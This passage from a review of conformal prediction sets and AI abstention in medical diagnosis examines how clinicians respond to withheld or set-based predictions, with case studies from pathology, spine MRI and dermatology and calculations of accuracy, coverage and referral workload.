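| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians then missed 18% more diagnoses than they had without AI (46% compared with 39%) and 35% more treatments. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

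The AI still improved accuracy overall. For the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right and always shown, accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% or 86% with it. Weighted by the number of predictions in each group, overall accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the wrong ones withheld. A hospital that looked only at these totals would not notice the missed treatments.

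Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations for the missed diagnoses. Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean the condition was absent, or they may have favoured the conditions whose scores they could see because those came to mind more easily. The abstention may also have made the case seem harder and led them to overthink it, as they rated such cases slightly more difficult. The first two explanations fit the results better, because clinicians became less likely to diagnose the withheld condition whether or not the patient had it. Overthinking alone would not obviously push their answers in one direction.

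Before using the version that abstained, clinicians had to correctly answer a question about whether an abstention meant the system was making no prediction. If they still read abstentions as negative results, one sentence of training was not enough to prevent it.

Abstaining can also change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 members of the public a series of financial choices. For about half of them, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six choices. On the last two choices, people who rated their own financial skills highly switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if it had sometimes abstained and 38% if it had always advised. Among the other participants, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists might likewise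 be more willing to take advice from software that gives it less often. But all the advice in this experiment was sound, so it doesn't show whether they would also accept more bad advice.

### Could a missing diagnosis count as evidence against it?

If clinicians read an explicit abstention as "no disease", they might also take a diagnosis's absence from a prediction set to mean that the patient doesn't have it. This is only a hypothesis, because Jabbour and colleagues did not test sets. Their abstention message also drew attention to the condition it concerned, whereas a set leaves a diagnosis out without any message.

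Unlike an abstention, the omission of a diagnosis from a set is usually some evidence against it, but clinicians may give that evidence too much weight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pulmonary embolism, and a system omits embolism from the sets of 630 of the 900 who don't. If it also omits embolism for 10 of the 100 who do, then 10 of the 640 patients whose sets omit embolism have one, or 1.6%. If it omits embolism for 50 of the 100, the figure is 50 of 680, or 7.4%, which is not much lower than the original 10%. A clinician can't tell from looking at a set which of these two systems produced it.

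Software could leave some diagnoses out of a set because they are unlikely and others because it can't assess them, and the clinician couldn't tell which were which. Listing the second kind as "not assessed" would at least make the difference visible. Researchers could test whether leaving a disease out of a set makes clinicians think it less likely. They would show clinicians the same case with and without the set, then ask how likely the disease is.

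### Flagging unreliable prostate diagnoses

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes an early medical example of the mixed rule. The system classified prostate biopsies as benign or cancer and flagged a biopsy for a pathologist when the prediction set contained both labels.

On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, the AI alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction and a 99.9% target, it made 1 error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for pathologists to review, or about 13 for each error caught. A laboratory with 200 such biopsies a day would have about 44 to review.

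Pathologists still have to diagnose the 175 flagged biopsies, and they make mistakes too. If they were wrong on more than 13 of the 175, or 7.4%, the combined system would make more errors than the AI alone. Olsson and colleagues cite an error rate of 2% for pathologists, but flagged biopsies may be harder to diagnose than average.

The calibration set is also too small to support the 99.9% target. The team calibrated each label separately, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. Under the usual formula, a 99.9% target needs at least 999 biopsies of each kind, and with fewer, every set would contain both labels. The team's calculation seems to leave out the formula's + 1 for the new patient. With 366 cancers, the usual formula supports a target of at most about 99.7%, which is still consistent with the single cancer the system missed.

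Rare kinds of tissue were much harder to classify. On 179 biopsies with unusual benign or cancerous patterns, the AI alone made 44 errors. The conformal system made 3, but flagged 143 biopsies (80%) as uncertain. That caution was sensible, although 3 of the 36 single labels it gave were wrong (8%), compared with 1 of 619 in the ordinary test. On images from a new scanner, the error rate exceeded the chosen limit at every setting, even with uncertain biopsies flagged. Olsson and colleagues found that about 49 biopsies were enough to detect this change statistically, after which the laboratory would need to recalibrate.

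Sets are better suited to another task in the same study, grading prostate cancer from 1 to 5, where pathologists often disagree. On 87 biopsies graded by 23 specialists, sets with an 80% coverage target contained 83% of the specialists' individual grades, and sets with more than one grade typically had two. A set of two grades rules out the other three and reflects a real disagreement among experts, whereas sending every such case to another pathologist might only add one more opinion.

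### When the right answer isn't on the list

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system designed to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on slides. It first rejects slides that look too different from its training data. It then discards uninformative parts of the remaining slides and builds a conformal set. If the set contains both cancer types, the case goes to a pathologist.

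With a 95% target, TRUECAM referred about 15 patients and cut the number of misdiagnosed patients from 14 to fewer than 4. The original model's reported accuracy implies that there were about 90 patients, so TRUECAM referred roughly one in six. Part of the improvement came from a better model, which at about 90% accuracy would have misdiagnosed around 9 patients without any referrals. Referral therefore removed only about 5 or 6 errors, and the improved model would have diagnosed most of the 15 referred patients correctly.

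A stricter target leads to more referrals. With a 99% target, a version that kept all parts of the slides made about one error per 100 patients but, judging from the published figures, referred roughly half of the patients.

The check for unfamiliar slides addresses a problem that larger sets can't solve. If a slide shows healthy lung tissue, even a set containing both cancer types is wrong. When the team mixed in an equal number of unfamiliar slides and turned the check off, coverage fell to 47.7%, almost exactly what one would expect if sets were right for 95% of the suitable slides and none of the unfamiliar ones.

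With the check set to catch 98% of the unfamiliar slides, coverage recovered to 93.1%, but the system also rejected 13.1% of the suitable ones. On a day with 200 suitable slides, it would reject about 26. If it then referred one in six of the remaining 174, pathologists would have about 55 to review in total. The true number could be lower, since some of the rejected slides might have been referred anyway.

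Zhang and colleagues have not tested TRUECAM with pathologists handling the referred cases. Its error rates, like those of the prostate system, therefore count only mistakes in the software's own answers and exclude any made in the cases it hands over.

### Matching the response to the uncertainty

A set is most useful when it probably contains the right diagnosis, it excludes most of the alternatives, and the clinician has a way to choose among the rest. The two prostate cancer grades meet these conditions, as do the eight or so candidate genes for an inherited eye disease when the next step is a genetic test. If the software only referred these cases, the clinician would not get information they could use.

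Referral is better when the set contains all or nearly all the possible diagnoses, since reading it takes attention but rules out almost nothing. It is also better when the image is unfamiliar or the disease may not be on the list, because the choices in the set would then be wrong. If a whole batch of images is unfamiliar, as after a change of scanner, the hospital should also stop relying on sets with only one diagnosis until it has recalibrated.

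Neither response helps when a singleton is wrong, so a hospital that uses the mixed rule should have clinicians fully review a random sample of singletons. Reviewing 10 of the 140 in the first row of the table would take an hour a day and find about one error.

Referral also requires someone to refer to. At night, a junior doctor may have to act before a specialist can look at the scan, and a set of two dangerous diagnoses is then more useful than a message that the software has abstained. During the day, a department could ask the specialist to record a diagnosis before seeing the set. This would prevent the set from influencing the first judgement but still remind the specialist of overlooked diagnoses, though it would add reading time to the cases that already take longest.

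## How can sets be made smaller and fitted to the decision?

Hospitals that show prediction sets can choose how to build them. Some designs shorten the sets without losing coverage. Others keep related diagnoses together, or account for the consequences of a decision and the doctor's ability to tell the candidate diagnoses apart. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs or simulated users, so it shows that the methods work as designed but not that they help clinicians.

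### Averaging over altered copies of an image

Sets are smaller when the classifier ranks the right label higher. Test-time augmentation improves the ranking without retraining the classifier. The software makes several altered copies of an image, such as flipped or cropped versions, runs the classifier on each and combines the outputs.

Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, add this to conformal prediction in three steps:

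1. Use a fifth of the held-out labelled images to learn how much weight each kind of alteration should get.
2. Compute the combined scores for the other four fifths, and calibrate the threshold on them as usual.
3. Apply the same alterations, weights and threshold to each new image.

The coverage guarantee survives because the first two steps use different images.

The average set for ImageNet photographs shrank from 5.64 labels to 4.89 with a 95% target, and from 37.8 to 31.2 with a 99% target. Across all experiments, the average reduction was 10% on ordinary images and 14% on corrupted ones. *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings*, MIT CSAIL's article about the work, emphasizes the largest reduction, which was about 30%.

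Most of the improvement came from correct labels that moved up from very low ranks, for example from 200th to 100th. The method corrected the top label for only 3% of the images whose sets shrank, so a clinician who sees only the top label would gain little.

The MIT article introduces the method with chest X-rays, but the experiments used no medical images. They used ImageNet, photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, and photographs of 200 kinds of bird. When a system chooses among only four diagnoses, its sets have much less room to shrink. The method gave no consistent improvement on the birds, perhaps because the team had only 2,827 labelled bird photographs for learning the weights and calibrating. Many hospitals would have fewer labelled images than that. Some alterations are also riskier in medicine. For example, flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which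 in a real patient would be an abnormal finding. The learned weights offer some protection because an unhelpful alteration can get a weight of zero, as blurring did.

*A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* (2024) uses medical images. It trains a network to choose a separate threshold for each image, aiming to keep sets small at a chosen error rate.

### Keeping severity grades together

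Suppose a classifier gives a patient's spine scan a probability of 0.42 for no disease, 0.12 for mild, 0.08 for moderate and 0.38 for severe. With a minimum probability of 0.15, the basic method returns {none, severe}. This set is odd for a disease that progresses by degrees, because it leaves out mild and moderate.

An ordinal set contains only adjacent grades. The software starts with the most probable grade and keeps adding the more probable neighbouring grade until their total probability passes a calibrated threshold. For this patient, a threshold of 0.90 would require all four grades, so avoiding the gap can make a set longer.

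Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, tested ordinal sets, which contain only adjacent grades, on lumbar stenosis, a narrowing in the lower spine that presses on nerves. They used 6,093 gradings that an existing AI system had made on the MRI scans of 409 patients, and took the true grades from the radiologists' reports. With a 90% coverage target, the ordinal sets had 90.1% coverage and averaged 1.28 of the four grades. The basic method, which doesn't require grades to be adjacent, performed almost identically, with 90.0% coverage and the same average size, because the AI almost never divided its probability between distant grades.

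The sets were least reliable where disease was most common. Coverage was 98.6% at the highest disc level examined, where stenosis was rare, and 83.2% at the second lowest, where it was most severe on average. Sets also missed mild and moderate stenosis more often than they missed severe stenosis or its absence. A designer could calibrate each disc level separately, but this would require many patients. The team calibrated on only 5% of patients, about 20 people, and coverage had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across random splits. About 300 independent gradings should give a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The actual figure is probably higher because each patient contributes up to 18 gradings, which resemble one another and so provide less information than gradings from different people would.

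The team also checked whether large sets could help identify scans with abnormalities. Of the 70 patients with the largest average sets, 17 had a significant abnormality in the image, such as metal hardware, blurring from movement or a large tumour, compared with 5 of 70 patients chosen at random. So a radiologist could reasonably look more closely at scans with large sets, although 53 of the 70 flagged scans had no such abnormality.

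### Building sets from costs

Neighbouring grades often lead to similar treatment. For diagnoses that have no natural order, the designer has to define which ones belong together. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the designer assign a penalty to every possible set, then looks for low-penalty sets that still meet the coverage target.

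In the simplest version, each diagnosis has its own penalty, such as the expense and discomfort of the test for it, and the cost of a set is the sum of its penalties. The software includes every diagnosis for which

probability ÷ penalty

reaches a calibrated threshold. If embolism has a probability of 0.20 and a penalty of 4, its ratio is 0.05. Muscle strain with a probability of 0.10 and a penalty of 1 has a ratio of 0.10, so it enters the set first. This would save scans, but it could be dangerous, because the penalty applies to listing a disease and not to missing it. The experiments assigned penalties to labels at random, so the savings they report don't tell us what a clinic would save.

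A more ambitious version counts how many disease categories a set covers. The set {basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma} covers one category, while {basal cell carcinoma, benign mole} covers two. The software adds diagnoses in an order based on their probability and the categories already in the set, then calibrates where to stop.

In the paper's main example, a photograph shows a squamous cell carcinoma. The ordinary set has nine diagnoses, including cancers, benign growths and conditions that aren't growths. The grouped set has five, all cancers from one family. A dermatologist could order a biopsy based on the grouped set without first choosing among the five.

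That example makes grouped sets look better than they were overall, because on average they were longer than ordinary sets. The table shows results for the photographs of 114 skin conditions that Lu, Lemay and colleagues used to study fairness, and for an easier version of that dataset without the conditions the classifier handled worst. The coverage target was 90%.

| Skin conditions | Method | Categories touched | Average set size |
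|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Ordinary | 6.1 | 41.8 |
| 114 | Grouped | 2.9 | 64.2 |
| 49 | Ordinary | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| 49 | Grouped | 3.1 | 29.4 |

A list of 64 skin conditions is too long to be useful, however it is grouped. Part of the problem is the classifier, whose top label was right for only 37% of photographs in the full version. In that version, short grouped sets were also less reliable than short ordinary ones. Among sets with fewer than ten conditions, coverage calculated from the published counts was about 78% for grouped sets and 90% for ordinary ones. Short grouped sets had coverage of about 98% in the easier version, so a better classifier may avoid this problem.

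I would worry more about the choice of cost.

Penalizing sets for the number of categories they contain discourages sets such as {benign mole, melanoma}, which clinicians most need to see. Grouping diagnoses by their next step would fit the decision better, but the next step can depend on what else is in the set. For example, a mole needs a biopsy only when melanoma is also possible.

The smallest sets don't always cost the least to produce either. *COINS* (2026) models skin diagnosis in two stages, with a clinical assessment for everyone, then a biopsy for patients whose diagnosis is still unsettled. A version tuned for set size gave smaller final sets than one tuned for cost, but it sent more patients for biopsy and scored worse when biopsy costs were included.

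When there are only a few labels, software can compare every possible set. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* has three labels, which can form seven sets. It finds each set's highest expected loss across several scenarios and chooses the set for which this is lowest, or the smaller set in a tie. This somewhat resembles the max-min rule of Kiyani and colleagues, described earlier, which also guards against bad scenarios.

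### Choosing the set for the person who reads it

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expert to choose a label from the set, and picks the error rate that makes the expert most accurate. A higher error rate leaves fewer wrong labels to choose from but excludes the right one more often. With m calibration cases, varying the error rate gives only m different thresholds for including a label, so the software can estimate the expert's accuracy at each and use the threshold with the highest estimate.

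The estimate comes from the expert's past mistakes. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses pneumonia in 50% of patients who have it, heart failure in 45% and embolism in 5%. If heart failure is not an option, the doctor's estimated accuracy for these patients rises to 50/(50 + 5), or 91%. This assumes that removing one option doesn't change the doctor's relative preference between the others, which is often untrue of real people. In simulations, experts still benefited when the assumption was badly wrong. The team's results suggest that an expert using the system would make about 80% fewer errors.

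Conformal sets are not always the best sets for this purpose. Suppose the same doctor mistakes heart failure for pneumonia just as often as the reverse, and recognises 90% of embolisms, with the errors split evenly. A patient has calibrated probabilities of 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure and 0.20 for embolism. The doctor's expected accuracy depends on the options as follows:

| Options | Expected accuracy |
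|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% |
| Pneumonia, heart failure | 42% |
| Pneumonia, embolism | 64% |
| All three | 58% |

A basic conformal set adds diagnoses in order of probability, so it can't include embolism without heart failure, and its best option here is to list all three. A greedy method starts with the best single diagnosis, repeatedly adds the one that most raises the doctor's expected accuracy, and stops when no addition would raise it. Here it would offer pneumonia and embolism, for an accuracy of 64%. But the greedy method doesn't guarantee coverage, and it depends on good estimates of which diseases the doctor confuses.

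*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) replaced the simulated experts with 2,751 people recruited online. The participants labelled 1,200 noisy photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing among 16 categories. Without help they were right 76% of the time, and the classifier 85%. One version of the system allowed only answers from the prediction set, and another added an "Other" option that let people choose any label.

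People were more accurate with the restricted version across the range of competitive error rates, probably because they chose "Other" too often when the set already contained the right label. When the set contained the right label, they also tended to do better if it was smaller, except on very easy images.

The team used this second pattern to find a good error rate with fewer trials. They assumed that someone who picked the right label from a set of five would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, so one answer provided information about many thresholds.

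These results may not carry over to doctors. The participants and the classifier had only the photograph, whereas a doctor may have noticed a swollen calf that isn't in the software's data. Forcing the doctor to choose from the set would waste that knowledge. In the United States, such a restriction would also be hard to reconcile with the FDA's view that exempt software must not replace or direct a professional's judgement.

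### When the set excludes an answer the doctor would have given

In the example above, limiting the doctor to pneumonia and embolism raises overall accuracy from 58% to 64%, but it also makes some correct diagnoses wrong. Of 100 such patients, 30 have heart failure, and the doctor alone would have diagnosed 15 of them correctly. The restriction makes all 15 of those diagnoses wrong, while correcting about 21 errors in the other patients.

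*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case where the system causes a person to be wrong when they would have been right alone. The paper assumes that shortening a set never turns a right answer into a wrong one, as long as the set still contains the right label. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the right label.

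This makes it possible to estimate harm before anyone uses the system. A hospital would collect doctors' unaided diagnoses for n patients with known conditions, then count the correct diagnoses that a given threshold would have excluded. The threshold is acceptable if

(excluded correct diagnoses + 1) / (n + 1)

is no higher than the chosen limit. With 999 patients and a limit of 1%, the sets could exclude at most nine diagnoses that doctors had got right.

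The team tested the method on people's answers to the same kind of noisy photographs. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A designer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up to protect answers that people would have got right without the restriction. The method also counts all errors equally. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where excluding a correct diagnosis of embolism is much worse than excluding one of muscle strain. The assumption behind the method can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same person answering with and without the restriction under identical conditions. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on the harm, and these are often far apart.

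### Lists that the clinician starts and the AI edits

A system can also begin with the clinician's own list. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person proposes a set of candidates, and the AI removes some and adds others. The AI uses one probability threshold for diagnoses on the person's list and another for all others. If these thresholds were 0.02 and 0.30, a diagnosis that the clinician listed would stay unless the AI gave it a probability below 0.02, while a new one would need a probability of at least 0.30.

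The designer sets one target for how often the AI must keep a correct diagnosis that the doctor listed, and another for how often it must add one that the doctor missed. Calibration uses past cases in which the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis for the first target, and cases in which it didn't for the second. The second group could be small. If doctors' lists contain the correct diagnosis for 87% of 500 patients, only 65 cases remain to calibrate the threshold for additions.

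The team tested the method on DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients generated from medical rules. They also simulated the human lists, taking the top one or two diagnoses from the dataset's differential for each patient. The table gives coverage and average set size.

| Starting list | List alone | Joint set, GPT-5 | GPT-5 alone | Joint set, GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
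| Two diagnoses | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

With GPT-5 and a starting list of two diagnoses, the joint sets were shorter than the original lists and more likely to contain the right diagnosis. The starting list cut GPT-4o's average set from 9.12 diagnoses to 3.14, but GPT-5's by only 0.3, and it would probably help a stronger model even less.

Real doctors may work less well with the AI than these simulated ones. They could make the same mistakes as the AI, for instance when a disease presents unusually, and the AI would then be less likely to add the diagnoses they missed. They may also change their lists if they know software will edit them. The team has an online version that adjusts the two thresholds as true diagnoses arrive, but it would face the same delays as the other updating methods described earlier.

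A later study, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), included human participants, though not doctors. Fifty online workers estimated how many shapes of a certain kind appeared in a cluttered image. They saw the image for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers, then saw the AI's set, looked at the image again briefly and revised their range.

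With one version of the system, workers whose first range was right abandoned the right number 35% of the time when the AI's set omitted it, compared with 5% when the set included it. With another version, workers whose first range was wrong ended up with the right number 36% of the time when the AI's set included it, compared with 6% when it didn't. Some of this difference may come from harder images, on which both people and AI do worse. Still, the result supports the concern that people treat an omission as evidence against an answer, even when they are free to keep that answer. In a medical version of the experiment on DDXPlus, a language model played the clinician, so it doesn't show how doctors would respond.

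### Order, probabilities and reasons

The same set can be presented in different ways. The experiments above directly tested the effect of letting people answer outside the set. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared showing physicians the AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answer, and the order made only a small difference to their final scores. The evidence on how to present the candidates themselves is less direct.

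The order of the diagnoses probably matters, since radiologists often repeated GPT-4's first suggestion when it was wrong. But none of the experiments described earlier showed people the same list in different orders. A direct test could show some doctors the most probable diagnosis first, some the most dangerous first, and some a random order.

Showing a probability for each diagnosis would let a doctor tell apart two patients who have the same set, but neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested sets with probabilities. Poorly calibrated probabilities could make doctors more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Rough categories such as "likely" and "possible" might be a reasonable compromise.

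Reasons for each candidate take longer to read, and their value for prediction sets is uncertain. Neither Everett and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues compared the same list with and without reasons. The most useful text might be a short note on how to tell the candidates apart, such as "check for a swollen calf" beside {pneumonia, pulmonary embolism}. Researchers could test all of these displays with the same classifier and cases, because none of them changes the diagnoses in the set.
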